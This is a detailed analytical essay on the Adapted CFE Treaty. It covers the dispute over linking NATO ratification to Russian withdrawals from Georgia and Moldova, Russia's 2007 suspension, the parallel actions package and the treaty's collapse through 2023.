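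Until Russia recognized Abkhazia as independent, both Russia and Georgia accepted that it was part of Georgia. They disagreed about whether Russia had closed its base at Gudauta, a dispute that inspectors could in principle have settled. After the recognition, Russia no longer needed to show that the base was closed, because it treated the Abkhaz authorities as the government entitled to host its troops. Georgia and NATO's members still regarded Abkhazia as Georgian territory, where only Georgia could consent to foreign forces, and inspections could not settle that disagreement.

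The wording of the Adapted Treaty would not have settled the dispute either, because its clause on host-state consent covers only equipment "on the territory of another State Party". Russia would have needed Georgia's consent if Abkhazia was Georgian, but Russia now held that Abkhazia was independent and therefore not the territory of any party. On that view, Russia could have accepted the rule in full and kept its tanks in Abkhazia.

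Dunay had described a similar danger five years earlier, recalling that in some occupied countries the occupying army was legitimised by new governments that had been "helped" to power. Abkhazia differs because its separatist authorities had ruled most of the region since 1993, well before the 2008 war. But they depended on Russian support, and Russia gave them the standing to consent when it recognised them.

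The war also undid part of the earlier reduction. By Felgenhauer's count, Russia had about 500 peacekeepers in South Ossetia and over 1,500 in Abkhazia before the war, and it claimed to have no bases in either region. In 2003 the peacekeepers' commander told reporters that there was no Russian military base in Gudauta "as such" (Interfax's *Russian peacekeepers in Abkhazia offer Gudauta base for inspection*). Russia now openly maintains bases in Abkhazia.

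None of the governments involved has changed its position since. In May 2026 the Council of Europe's 46 member states decided for the thirteenth time that Russia was breaching its obligations, including those under the 2008 ceasefire, according to Caucasus Watch's *Council Of Europe Reaffirms Unified Stance On Georgia Conflict Condemning Russia*. *With Abkhazia and South Ossetia, Russia Holds a Poisoned Chalice* (Vartanyan, 2026) reports that the Kremlin has meanwhile given one of its most senior officials, Sergei Kiriyenko, the task of strengthening its oversight of both regions.

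Russia now has a naval base at Ochamchire, with a container port that it helped pay for. In October 2026 Russian traders were considering a logistics company's proposal to ship grain from there to Turkey, because Ukrainian attacks had almost stopped exports from Russia's main Black Sea ports (Safronov (2026), *Russia Plans to Export Grain Through Ochamchire Naval Base in Abkhazia*). In August the Russian defence ministry announced that it had built a school at its military base in Abkhazia for 300 children of servicemen, RIA Novosti reported.

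## Were the withdrawals a condition of the treaty? Russia's case and NATO's

By the end of 2007 the dispute was about a few hundred Russian soldiers at Gudauta and the troops and ammunition left in Transnistria. Russia and NATO had been arguing for five years about how Russia's promises were connected to the treaty. Whether NATO could fairly delay new caps on weapons across Europe over what remained depended on that connection.

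### The two cases

President Putin put Russia's case in his annual address to parliament on 26 April 2007. He argued that the treaty was "not linked with the Istanbul agreement from a legal point of view" and that NATO's members were avoiding ratification "under false pretexts" while setting up bases near Russia's borders, according to Civil Georgia's *Putin Imposes Moratorium on CFE Treaty*. He proposed that Russia stop implementing the original treaty until all NATO countries had ratified the adapted one and begun to "strictly adhere to it, as Russia does today unilaterally", as quoted in RIA Novosti's *Putin proposes moratorium on CFE treaty* (2007). U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Putin's State of the Federation Address* (2007) reported that the proposal drew the loudest applause of the speech.

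Russian diplomats had been making the same argument in more detail. They held that Russia's promises on Moldova and Georgia were political and partly bilateral, and that nothing in the Adapted Treaty made those promises a condition of its entry into force. They added that all thirty governments had undertaken in the CFE Final Act to "move forward expeditiously" with ratification. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia's chief delegate, Anatoly Antonov, claimed at the 2006 review conference that Russia had fulfilled all its obligations under the treaty itself.

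NATO's governments treated the treaty, the Final Act and the promises as a single package, agreed at the same summit. They could point to the Adapted Treaty's preamble, which takes note of the Final Act and the political commitments in it. They could also argue that Russia was flouting the treaty's rule on host-state consent by keeping forces in Moldova and Georgia without it. Dunay records that in December 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, called the Istanbul commitments "a prerequisite for us to move forward on ratification".

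Georgia and Moldova, the two countries concerned, also linked ratification to Russia's Istanbul commitments. At the 2001 review conference, Georgia's delegation warned that its parliament would not ratify the treaty unless Russia fully carried out its commitments. Moldova was less blunt, but said "unconditional implementation" of the Istanbul decisions was of "paramount importance" for early ratification. Neither country was hostile to the treaty. Georgia's ambassador, Sikharulidze (2007), testified at a hearing on European security that his country was "greatly interested in seeing the Adapted Treaty enter into force", then immediately turned to the promises in the 1999 joint statement.

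Both sides conflated three questions that have different answers: whether a signatory was legally free to delay ratification, whether the Final Act made ratification conditional on the withdrawals, and whether the withdrawals were related to the treaty's subject.

### Were the signatories free to delay?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules on how states make and end treaties. Its Article 14, in the official British text, FCDO (1980), covers treaties to which states consent by ratification. Signing such a treaty does not oblige a state to ratify it. The interval between signature and ratification exists so that governments can consult their parliaments, which would be pointless if the parliaments had to agree. The Adapted Treaty also required ratification. Article XXII in the Tractatenblad text provided that each state would ratify "in accordance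 with its constitutional procedures", and the parties set no deadline.

Signing a treaty does have one legal effect. Article 18 of the convention, quoted in Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, bars a signatory from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it awaits the treaty's entry into force, provided that this "is not unduly delayed". *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* describes the obligation as relatively vague, because the article does not define what counts as a breach or what follows from one.

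Even on a generous reading, the article did not help Russia much. A signatory might defeat the purpose of a treaty on weapons ceilings by building up its forces so far that the ceilings became meaningless. NATO's members did not do this, and in 1999 they were already well below the new limits. Declining to ratify cannot itself be a breach, because signing would then amount to ratifying. The allies had not given up the treaty, either. On the day of Putin's speech, NATO's Secretary General, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, said it was "important that the Adapted CFE is ratified", according to DW's *Security Dispute* (2007).

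Russia could have argued that the Adapted Treaty's entry into force had been "unduly delayed". Russia had ratified in December 2004, and by 2007 more than seven years had passed since the signing. If the delay was undue, Russia no longer had to avoid acts that would defeat the Adapted Treaty's purpose. But this would not have obliged other states to ratify or affected the original treaty, which was in force and was the one Putin proposed to stop implementing.

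NATO's members were therefore legally free to wait. Russia's better complaint was political: more than seven years after the allies had undertaken to move expeditiously, none of them had ratified. But that undertaking, like Russia's own promises, was only politically binding. Russia could not insist that NATO honor the undertaking without accepting that it had to keep its own promises, and it was late with several of them.

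Russia was also slow to ratify. The draft law reached its parliament only in February 2002, more than two years after the summit, and Russia deposited its ratification almost three years after that. Dunay cites Russian experts who thought their country would be in a far better position to press others once it had ratified the treaty.

Putin also exaggerated Russia's record. According to the U.S. Embassy's cable, he told parliament that Russia had complied with the treaty even when this put it at a disadvantage in the Chechen war. But Russia exceeded its flank limits for the first two years of that war, and then met only the higher limits of the Adapted Treaty.

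Russia's case was strongest in 2002. Russia was within the new flank limits, it had removed its heavy weapons from Moldova on time, and the deadline for withdrawing its soldiers had not yet passed. Georgia shared responsibility, at least formally, for the failure to settle the future of Batumi and Akhalkalaki during 2000. A government that accepted Russia's word about Gudauta could have started to ratify that year on the grounds that Russia had met its obligations so far. By January 2004 no government could make that argument, because Russia had missed even the softer deadline for Moldova that the OSCE's ministers had set in Porto.

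NATO was free to wait, and Dunay thought that either waiting or ratifying was defensible, but he preferred to ratify "up front", as a reward for what Russia had already done. Ratification in so many countries would take long enough for NATO to keep up some gentle pressure, and a signatory in one of the conflict zones could always block the treaty on its own.

### Did the Final Act make ratification conditional?

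The texts favour Russia's case. In the Final Act, the thirty states undertook to move towards ratification. "In this context" they took note of Russia's statement of 1 November 1999, and in particular of its commitment to "agreed levels of armaments and equipment", which meant its promise to return to the flank limits. Separate paragraphs later in the document cover Moldova and Georgia, and they do not mention ratification. The Final Act therefore gives some support to the condition that Clinton and NATO's ministers set in late 1999, but much less to the one NATO added later.

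Some states wrote explicit conditions into their commitments. The Czech Republic and Hungary stated in their annexes that their lower ceilings would take effect only "upon successful and satisfactory conclusion of the adaptation process". Poland made its restraint depend on restraint by its neighbours, and named Russia's forces in Kaliningrad. No state wrote a similar condition linking ratification to Russia's bases in Georgia or its troops in Moldova, and Russia would presumably have refused to sign one.

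In the preamble of the Adapted Treaty, the parties declared that they had "taken note" of the Final Act and of certain states' "political commitments", but taking note of a promise does not make it a treaty obligation. Article I lists the protocols that are meant to have treaty force, from the tables of ceilings to the rules on inspection, and makes each of them "an integral part of this Treaty", but it does not list the Final Act.

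Some accounts nonetheless describe the promises as treaty terms. Civil Georgia's report on Putin's speech called the withdrawals "one of the requirements" of the treaty signed in Istanbul. The Jamestown Foundation described them as an integral part of the Adapted Treaty, and later answered Putin's denial of any link by saying that all the documents belonged to the final act of the 1999 conference. That is nearly right, except that the promise to remove the soldiers from Moldova is in the summit declaration. But including two promises in one document does not make either a condition of the other.

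NATO's own wording was more careful. In July 2007, after a conference at which 25 of the 30 parties had supported its proposals, NATO (2007) called for entry into force "in a manner consistent with the Alliance's position of principle" and recalled the allies' views on the importance of the remaining commitments. A position of principle is a policy, as was Powell's "prerequisite for us," and the allies could have relaxed it. At the 2006 review conference, the German delegation tried to do so, over the objections of Romania and others, by offering Russia compromise wording that loosened the link between ratification and the commitments. Russia rejected the offer.

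NATO's word "package" still fairly describes how the governments reached agreement. In their joint statement, Russia and Georgia begin by citing two paragraphs of the March 1999 decision on how to adapt the treaty, use the treaty's own categories of weapons, and confirm that they intend to implement the adapted treaty properly. This makes it difficult to regard the statement as a matter between those two countries alone. The thirty states also agreed to review "the above elements" together in May 2001, which included both ratification and the withdrawals. The timing is also consistent with a package. The original treaty took almost two years to enter into force, and at that pace the adapted treaty would have done so in late 2001, around the time Russia was due to have its heavy weapons out of Moldova.

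Russia's promises to withdraw were thus part of the bargain that produced the treaty, although the governments never agreed what would happen if Russia did not keep them. NATO was entitled to withhold ratification until Russia did so, but it could not show that Russia had accepted this condition.

### Were the withdrawals unrelated to the caps?

In January 2003 the Russian foreign ministry's spokesman, Alexander Yakovenko, said that the agreements on Georgia and Moldova had "no bearing on the CFE Treaty". For Georgia, this was wrong, because Russia had more armoured combat vehicles there in 1999 than the Adapted Treaty would have allowed. Georgia's territorial ceiling was 220, and a basic temporary deployment would have allowed 241 more, for a total of 461. Georgia could not host the larger exceptional deployments because it was in the old flank zone. Russia alone had 481 at its Georgian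 bases, so the total would have exceeded the limit even if the Georgian army had owned none. The new caps could not work without the reductions in the joint statement.

Host-state consent was also part of how the parties would count weapons. Article V made each state responsible for keeping the equipment it owned on its territory, plus any foreign equipment "that it permits to be present", within its territorial ceiling. Article XIII required the host to report such equipment, and its notifications served as the evidence of its consent. A government that had not consented to a foreign tank would have had nothing to report, but the tank would still have counted against the ceiling. In a place like Gudauta, the host also could not have taken inspectors to see it.

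Russia's delegates defended the remaining troops as peacekeepers. The treaty exempts the equipment of peace operations from the host's territorial ceiling, but only for operations under a resolution or decision of the UN Security Council or the OSCE. The force in Abkhazia served the CIS, which the clause does not mention. The exemption also applies only to the ceiling, so Russia would still have needed Georgia's consent.

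On Moldova, the Russian delegates also relied on bilateral arrangements. This argument was reasonable for the few hundred Russians who served in a joint force with Moldovan soldiers, but much weaker for the rest of the garrison, which Moldova had been asking Russia to remove for years.

Russia did not dispute the rule of consent itself. Dunay points out that the rule follows from state sovereignty and so was already part of general international law. He quotes a Russian expert, Vladislav Chernov, who wrote that "even without the treaty it would be difficult to disagree with this principle". The original treaty also contained the principle, so Antonov's claim that Russia had fulfilled its obligations could be challenged under the treaty in force, without relying on the unratified Adapted Treaty.

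But the withdrawals were much more closely connected to the caps in 1999 than when NATO later made them its only condition. By then Russia had reduced its equipment in Georgia below the promised levels, and its remaining commitments in Moldova fell outside both the caps and the clause on consent.

The tanks of the separatist forces in Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia got less attention, although they did concern the caps. Article IV of the Adapted Treaty required a state party to account for and control all weapons of the capped types in the treaty area, but no party acknowledged controlling these tanks. Any party could have raised the matter under the treaty's procedures, and a state's inability to exercise its authority would not have released it from its obligations. These weapons, which Russia refused to discuss in 2006, were more clearly a matter for the treaty than the ammunition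 at Cobasna.

### Russia's own conditions

Russia objected to linkage in principle but practised it. In February 2003, five weeks after his remark about "no bearing", Yakovenko answered a question about reports that the United States might move bases from Germany to Poland. He said this would contradict several political commitments, including a December 1998 NATO statement about not permanently stationing substantial additional combat forces. The thirty states had taken note of that statement in the Final Act, much as they noted or welcomed the promises on Moldova and Georgia. This time the foreign ministry stressed that the whole complex of obligations was "an integral part of the adapted CFE Treaty".

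The Duma set out Russia's conditions most fully in a statement it adopted when it approved the Adapted Treaty in 2004, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces. Russia lodged the statement with its ratification, and the depositary lists no objection to it. Until the treaty entered into force, Russia would keep the political commitments it had made "during and as a result of" the adaptation talks "on condition that" all the other parties kept theirs, including the commitment to ratify expeditiously. The Duma gave military restraint in certain regions as an example of Russia's commitments, which must mean Kaliningrad and Pskov, but the wording is broad enough to include the promises on Moldova and Georgia.

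Read literally, this created a deadlock. Georgia would not ratify until Russia had kept its promises, and Russia did not have to keep them unless every other party, including Georgia, moved towards ratification. NATO also linked the two steps, but in the opposite order.

The Duma also listed "exceptional circumstances" in which Russia might take measures affecting the treaty. One was a failure by other states to honour the NATO statement of 1998 or the promises in annexes 1 to 4 and 7 to 11 of the Final Act. These nine annexes contain political promises about ceilings by the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, all NATO members by 2004. They have the same legal status as annex 14, on Georgia, which the Duma left out. A defender of Russia could reasonably reply that ceilings are closer to the treaty's subject than bases are, but could then no longer argue that merely political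 promises cannot affect the treaty.

Other circumstances on the list went well beyond weapons ceilings, including the use of force by any party against any state in breach of the UN Charter, and "a radical alteration in the military and political situation" since 2004. The treaty's withdrawal clause is narrower and requires extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The Duma also assumed that parties which had joined an alliance since 1999, as Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia had just done, would lower their territorial ceilings, though Romania and Bulgaria had not promised this in the Final Act. The Duma said in a single paragraph that Russia, when negotiating military agreements with another party, would take account of that state's position on both the Adapted Treaty and the presence of Russian troops on its territory. Russian diplomats were telling NATO to keep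 those two subjects separate.

Russia attached its conditions to a ratification that it deposited, while NATO's members withheld their ratifications until Russia met theirs. If the other states had ratified, the treaty could have entered into force with the Duma's conditions attached, and the parties could have argued about them afterwards.

Russia eventually used the list when it gave notice in June 2023 that it was leaving the original treaty. Its representative in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, recalled the Duma's 2004 declaration. He named NATO members' failure to comply with "the political commitments undertaken in Istanbul" on ratification among the events that had jeopardised Russia's supreme interests (Gavrilov, 2023, *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*).

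## Offers to exchange ratification for withdrawal, and the end of the treaty

In 2007, Russia tried to bring the Adapted Treaty into force by threatening to stop implementing the original treaty unless NATO's members ratified the new one. In response, NATO offered to ratify in stages while Russia settled the disputes over its forces in Georgia and Moldova.

### Russia's six demands

On 28 May 2007, a month after Putin's speech to parliament, Russia called an extraordinary conference of the thirty parties, which met in Vienna from 11 to 15 June. Antonov, again Russia's chief delegate, circulated six demands, which RFE/RL listed in a report from the conference. Lachowski, in the SIPRI yearbook's account of that year, gives the dates that Russia proposed:

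| Demand | Russia's timetable |
|---|---|
| Bring the Adapted Treaty into force | Start ratifying by 1 October 2007 and finish by 15 June 2008; apply the treaty, at least provisionally, from 1 July 2008 |
| Extend the treaty to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Participation from 1 October 2007, accession by 1 March 2008 |
| Lower NATO's limits to compensate for its enlargement | Original treaty's limits by 1 January 2008, Adapted Treaty's ceilings by 15 June 2008 |
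| Abolish the flank limits on Russian territory | Decision by 15 June 2008 |
| Agree on how other new states could join | Talks from 1 July 2008 |
| Define "substantial combat forces" | Draft by 1 October 2008 |

The phrase "substantial combat forces" comes from NATO's 1997 pledge to defend its members by reinforcing them when necessary rather than by permanently stationing more such forces. NATO never said how many troops would be substantial. By 2007 the United States was planning to rotate parts of a brigade through bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and argued that a force smaller than a brigade did not count as substantial. Russia claimed that 5,000 American soldiers would go to each country.

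Russia's timetable did not require it to do anything in Georgia or Moldova, and Russian delegates still treated those issues as bilateral matters. Russia also wanted to start renegotiating the Adapted Treaty as soon as it took effect, which Antonov called "an adaptation of the adapted CFE Treaty".

Some of the demands were easy to meet. The Baltic states had repeatedly said they would join the Adapted Treaty once it was in force, although Russia wanted them to join four months before then, when the only treaty in force would have had no accession clause. NATO could have accepted lower limits with little difficulty, since its members' forces were far below the existing ones. Abolishing the flank limits was much harder. According to Witkowsky and colleagues, these limits were the central feature of the treaty for Turkey and Norway, which lie next to the zones where they applied.

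Not everyone in Moscow thought the treaty hurt Russia. Lachowski cites an August 2007 article by the Russian analyst Khramchikhin, who pointed out that Russia was not using its full quotas and that NATO had cut its forces in Europe. Khramchikhin argued that without the limits, NATO could choose to outnumber Russia by 10 or 15 to one, instead of two or three to one.

The 22 NATO members that belonged to the treaty replied with a draft final document, reproduced in NATO's *CFE Extraordinary Conference concludes* (2007). Under it, all thirty states would "intensify efforts" to fulfil the remaining Istanbul commitments and would take no step that harmed the Adapted Treaty's prospects. They would hold another extraordinary conference in the autumn and a seminar on implementation in the winter, and would review how the Adapted Treaty worked once it was in force. Russia most wanted a date by which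 parliaments would start ratifying, but the draft gave none. Separately, American diplomats proposed an international peacekeeping force for Transnistria that would include Russian troops.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant called Russia's proposals an "ultimatum". The conference ended without an agreed document. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO Holds Firmly at Extraordinary CFE Conference with Russia* concluded that NATO had called the Kremlin's bluff. Four weeks after the conference, Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty.

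### What Russia suspended

The decree of 13 July 2007 gave the other parties 150 days' notice. The foreign ministry called the original treaty "hopelessly outdated" in an explanation that Loshchinin (2007) forwarded to the Conference on Disarmament in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*. In November both houses of the Russian parliament voted unanimously for a law confirming the suspension.

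Russia's suspension of the treaty took effect at midnight Moscow time on 12 December 2007. According to a Russian statement in OSCE's *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2007), Russia stopped providing information, receiving inspectors and sending its own. It said it would no longer consider itself bound by any of the treaty's limits, including those on the flanks, though it was not planning to build up its forces "on a massive scale" or concentrate them on its neighbours' borders. As a gesture of goodwill, it circulated a summary of its equipment totals that month. It also kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group.

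Other governments could no longer use the treaty to check where Russia kept its tanks. They still had the Vienna Document, a politically binding OSCE agreement under which states exchange military data and accept a few visits a year. Witkowsky and colleagues explain that its data were much less detailed and its visits less rigorous than those under the CFE Treaty, and that it did not require states to report permanent moves of equipment. Once the CFE inspections stopped, so many countries wanted to visit Russian forces that they used up the annual quota early each year.

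NATO called Russia's suspension "a unilateral measure not provided for" in the treaty. *Alliance's statement on the Russian Federation's "suspension" of its CFE obligations* (2007) urged Russia to reverse it, but the allies chose not to respond in kind. They sent Russia their own annual data that same week.

The treaty allows a state to withdraw but does not mention suspension. A state that withdraws must give 150 days' notice and name the extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests. Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, thought Russia was probably relying on the withdrawal clause, since it gave 150 days' notice and listed six "exceptional circumstances".

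Hollis considers it uncertain whether a right to withdraw from a treaty includes a right to suspend it. Suspension does less harm than withdrawal, because the parties can resume where they stopped, so it would be odd to allow only the more damaging step. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with withdrawal and suspension in separate articles, and nothing in it suggests that one right includes the other. Even if the suspension was valid, Russia would still have had a duty to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Hollis found no clear answer to whether that duty barred Russia from exceeding the treaty's limits.

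No court or other outside body was responsible for settling these questions, and the allies did not press them. Before the suspension, a NATO fact sheet had warned that a moratorium would be a "direct violation of the treaty", but the December statement was milder. NATO still hoped to bring Russia back to the treaty.

Russia's wish to bargain explains better than Russian law why it suspended the treaty rather than leaving it. By staying in, it could offer to resume inspections in return for concessions. In its December statement Russia called suspension "not an end in itself but a means" of restoring the treaty, and repeated most of its June demands, now without dates. Hollis notes that under Russian law the president could suspend a treaty by decree in urgent cases but could not end one alone. That explains the form of the July decree, but by November the parliament was voting unanimously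 for whatever the Kremlin proposed on the subject and could presumably have approved a withdrawal.

### The parallel actions package

Russia's threat to suspend the treaty led to an offer. Between July and September 2007, the United States worked out a plan of "parallel actions" in consultation with its allies and Russia, under which both sides would act at the same time. It presented the plan to all thirty parties at an informal meeting in Bad Saarow, near Berlin, in early October.

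Socor's *"Action for action" on the CFE treaty* gives the dates in that version. By 31 December 2007, Russia would withdraw its forces from Gudauta and formally transfer the base to Georgia, with verification, or agree on another arrangement with Georgia. By 15 February 2008, it would complete its withdrawal from Moldova or take part in a smaller peacekeeping presence there under the OSCE or another international mandate. Meanwhile, NATO's members would take steps towards ratification at set points from late November, and the Adapted Treaty would enter into force in the summer of 2008.

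The allies published the general terms on 28 March 2008, in NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE*. By then both of Russia's deadlines in the October plan had passed, and the statement contained no new ones. It set out the sequence as follows:

1. NATO and Russia would agree on the whole package.
2. NATO's members would then move forward on ratification "in parallel with implementation of specific, agreed steps" by Russia on its forces and facilities in Georgia and Moldova.
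3. While this was going on, NATO and Russia would urge all parties to observe the Adapted Treaty's ceilings as a political commitment. They would also define "substantial combat forces", and the NATO members outside the treaty would publicly repeat that they were ready to join.
4. After the treaty entered into force, the parties would review it and consider changing the ceilings "where possible". Russia could raise its concerns about any part of the treaty at that point.

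This was a change from NATO's policy since 2002, which required Russia to fulfil its remaining commitments before the allies would ratify. Kramer (2007), a State Department official, told a US congressional commission in *Twenty-First Century Security in the OSCE Region* that some allies were now open to starting ratification while Russia was still completing its withdrawals. Kramer wanted to use the differences between the allies' ratification procedures to send Moscow a "constructive signal", presumably by having the countries with quick procedures go first.

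The October plan also reduced what Russia had to do. Socor, a persistent critic of Russian policy, objected that the United States was making concessions before negotiations had begun. The Moldovan alternative would have made a remaining Russian presence legitimate without limiting how long it could last, and under an OSCE mandate Russia could have obstructed any decision it disliked. Socor also feared that Russia would wait, since the plan's tight schedule suggested that the West was in a hurry. Socor's objection to the concessions is stronger for Moldova than for Georgia, because the 1999 joint statement had already left room for shared use of Gudauta.

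The offer was fairly safe for NATO because the treaty needed all thirty ratifications, so most allies could have ratified it while one waited until the last Russian soldier had left. For the same reason, the early ratifications would have done little for Russia. Under the October plan, it would have had to settle both disputes by mid-February in return for votes in foreign parliaments that would give it nothing until the summer. The flank limits, which Russia most wanted to remove, would come up only in the later review, and NATO's March 2008 statement still described the flank regime as essential.

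Lachowski identifies two obstacles that the negotiators could not overcome in the autumn of 2007: disagreement over what the Istanbul commitments consisted of, and Russia's demand to lift the flank limits. Kramer rejected Russia's distinction between commitments that concerned the treaty and those that did not, saying there "never were two classes of commitments". The package therefore offered ratification in exchange for steps that Russia said it was not obliged to take.

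The allies also disagreed among themselves. Germany and France leaned towards concessions, while other members insisted on a strict link between the withdrawals and ratification. Kramer was nevertheless "rather encouraged" by a meeting with Russian officials in Berlin that October. The Americans were considering a civilian mission to replace the peacekeepers in Transnistria, and the Georgian government had asked them to help find a solution for Gudauta.

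The war of August 2008 made the Georgian half of the package almost impossible to carry out, because Russia then recognised Abkhazia as a state and could hardly transfer Gudauta to Georgia. Around the end of that year, Russia replied to NATO that calling the allies' proposals constructive would be "at least naive", and that the package was only an attempt to respond to the initiatives Russia had put forward in June 2007. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, published the reply. More than a year after the suspension, the Russian foreign ministry was still offering to resume honouring the treaty if NATO accepted Russia's amendments, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Pitches New CFE Treaty*.

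### Four options for Washington

By early 2010 the talks on the package were at an impasse, Witkowsky said at the launch of a paper co-written with Garnett and McCausland (Brookings, *Salvaging the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*, 2010). The three, who had all worked on conventional arms control in the US government, set out four options for Washington.

The most cautious option was to keep the parallel actions package and add some inducements. NATO's members could declare lower ceilings without waiting for the Adapted Treaty, and the Baltic states could announce the ceilings they would accept when they joined. Neither declaration would be legally binding. The three authors doubted that lower ceilings would impress Moscow, because the allies' forces were already far below the existing ones. In January 2009 the United States had 90 tanks in Europe and was allowed 4,006. The three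 also considered scepticism about the whole approach "fully warranted" after the Georgian war, and thought it might be useful mainly for showing that Washington had tried.

A bolder version would open the flank limits to negotiation before the Adapted Treaty entered into force. Russia would first have to resume inspections and data exchange and start serious talks with Georgia and Moldova. The negotiators might then replace the legal limits with political commitments and extra transparency. Turkey and Norway would have to take part directly, and they would probably agree only if they thought the treaty would otherwise be lost. Russia's two earlier rounds of flank relief had each required long negotiations.

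The third option was provisional application, which means applying a treaty's rules for a time before it has entered into force. The parties had done this with the original treaty in 1992. NATO's members and the other parties would now commit themselves to observe the Adapted Treaty for a fixed period, for example six to 18 months. In return Russia would have to:

- implement the Adapted Treaty itself, including its inspections and data exchange;
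- engage on the package of measures for Georgia;
- resume talks on an international mandate for its peacekeepers in Moldova.

Witkowsky and colleagues considered two forms of provisional application. Under the stricter one, it would continue beyond the first period only if Russia had reached agreement with Georgia and Moldova. Under the looser one, NATO would set no conditions at the start but would end it after that period if Russia had not found satisfactory solutions. In either case, the allies would be prepared to abandon the treaty if the attempt failed.

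Applying the adapted treaty provisionally would have reversed the order NATO had insisted on. Russia would have received the new treaty first, for a limited time, and would have had to act on Georgia and Moldova to keep it. The burden on NATO would have been small, since provisional application required more reporting but no change in anyone's forces. Russia had proposed provisional application at the 2006 review conference and again in its 2007 timetable, and Belarus had suggested it too, so Moscow might have been interested.

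Provisional application was open to serious objections at home and abroad. The Senate might have accused the president of evading its right to approve treaties, which it had defended with some force in 1997. Georgia and Moldova would have protested if the conditions were weak, and Congress would probably have supported them. Provisional application would also have brought the new clause on host-state consent into use while Russia and Georgia disagreed about whose consent counted in Abkhazia. The three authors recommended testing the idea carefully in Moscow before trying it. The offer would have been more promising in 2006 or 2007, when Russia was still implementing the original treaty and treated Abkhazia as part of Georgia.

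The last option was for the United States and its allies to stop implementing some or all of the treaty and try to arrange a "soft landing", perhaps by persuading all the parties to keep observing the ceilings as a political promise. The danger was that Washington would take the blame for the treaty's end, and that the Baltic states would want more American exercises and troops to reassure them.

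### The talks among 36 states

The Obama administration decided to resume negotiations. In February 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton appointed Victoria Nuland, a former American ambassador to NATO, as special envoy for conventional forces in Europe. The talks that followed included 36 states, made up of the 30 treaty parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty (Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia). The Baltic states therefore took part from the beginning, as Russia had wanted.

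The negotiators set aside the exchange of ratification for withdrawal and tried to agree on a framework, a short statement of principles to guide later negotiations on modernised limits and inspections. This spared them from arguing over each base and ammunition depot, but one of the principles was host-state consent, which revived the dispute over Georgia.

NATO's members and Georgia wanted the framework to tie consent to a state's internationally recognised borders, and Georgia's include Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia would not accept wording that treated the two regions as Georgian. But without a reference to borders, Georgia would have been signing a document that seemed to let the separatist governments give consent.

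Witkowsky and colleagues had recommended a "status-neutral" solution for Georgia that would not favour either side's view of who owned the regions. That might have worked for inspections, since an inspector can count tanks without saying whose land they are on. Neutrality was much harder to achieve in a rule on consent, because the rule has to identify the state whose consent is needed.

NATO also wanted Russia to resume sharing data and accepting inspections during the negotiations, but Russia refused to return to the original treaty as a condition for talks on a new one. The talks stopped in 2011 without a framework.

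### The treaty ends in stages

For almost four years after the suspension, NATO's members kept sending Russia their data and offering it inspections but received neither in return. On 22 November 2011 Nuland, by then the State Department's spokesperson, announced that the United States would stop doing so. The other NATO members in the treaty, as well as Georgia and Moldova, also stopped sharing treaty data with Russia but continued to exchange it with the remaining parties. The United States offered to resume full implementation if Russia did the same.

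Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. That November, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, Foreign Minister Lavrov declared the treaty dead and said there would be "no return" to it. In March 2015 Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group, the last treaty activity in which it still took part. It asked Belarus to represent its interests there and legally remained a party to the treaty.

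Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, this time following the treaty's withdrawal clause. It ceased to be a party on 7 November. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that Russia had blamed its earlier steps in 2007 and 2015 on NATO's failure to ratify the Adapted Treaty. Non-ratification was again among its reasons in 2023, but the Delegation of the Russian Federation in Vienna described military changes in northern Europe, where Finland had joined NATO that April, as "the last straw". The delegation called the treaty "a relic of the past" and ruled out a return.

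NATO announced on the day of the withdrawal that its members in the treaty would suspend it. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA suspends fulfillment of obligations under CFE Treaty from Dec 7* quotes the White House's explanation that Russia's withdrawal and its war were a "fundamental change of circumstances". The United States suspended its obligations towards every other party, including its allies, so it also stopped the exchanges that had continued since 2011. Like Russia in 2007, it could not cite a suspension clause in the treaty. It relied on general international law, under which a fundamental change of circumstances can justify suspension, though Hollis had noted in 2007 that the standard is high.

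The treaty still formally exists for the states that did not withdraw. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (March 2025), Simonet asked whether the treaty could at least inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. As an adviser to France's delegation to the OSCE from 2008 to 2012, Simonet had worked on the attempts to revive it.

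## Did the linkage cause the caps to fail?

NATO's refusal to ratify could have kept the Adapted Treaty from entering into force, driven Russia out of the original treaty, and led Russia to withdraw troops it would otherwise have left in place. These are separate effects, and people who argue over whether the linkage "failed" often have only one of them in mind.

### Four explanations

Kühn blames the linkage itself. In this account, Congress tied the treaty to two local conflicts, NATO adopted the demand, and Russia eventually lost patience. Russia's long patience is good evidence for Kühn. Wilcox points out that Russia spent six years getting relief from the flank limits and three more negotiating the adaptation. It ratified the adapted treaty in 2004 although no NATO member had done so, then waited another three years before suspending the original treaty. A government that saw no value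 in the caps would hardly have taken such trouble. Russia also gave early warning. Dunay quotes a January 2003 statement by Yakovenko, the foreign ministry's spokesman, that further delay might cause "an erosion of the Treaty" that would threaten its existence.

NATO governments blamed Russia for breaking its word. Socor, writing for the Jamestown Foundation after the 2006 review conference, added that the prospect of ratification gave Russia a reason to finish its withdrawals, which it would lose if Western countries ratified first. Russia's failure to meet even the softer deadline that OSCE ministers set in Porto for withdrawing from Moldova supports this view.

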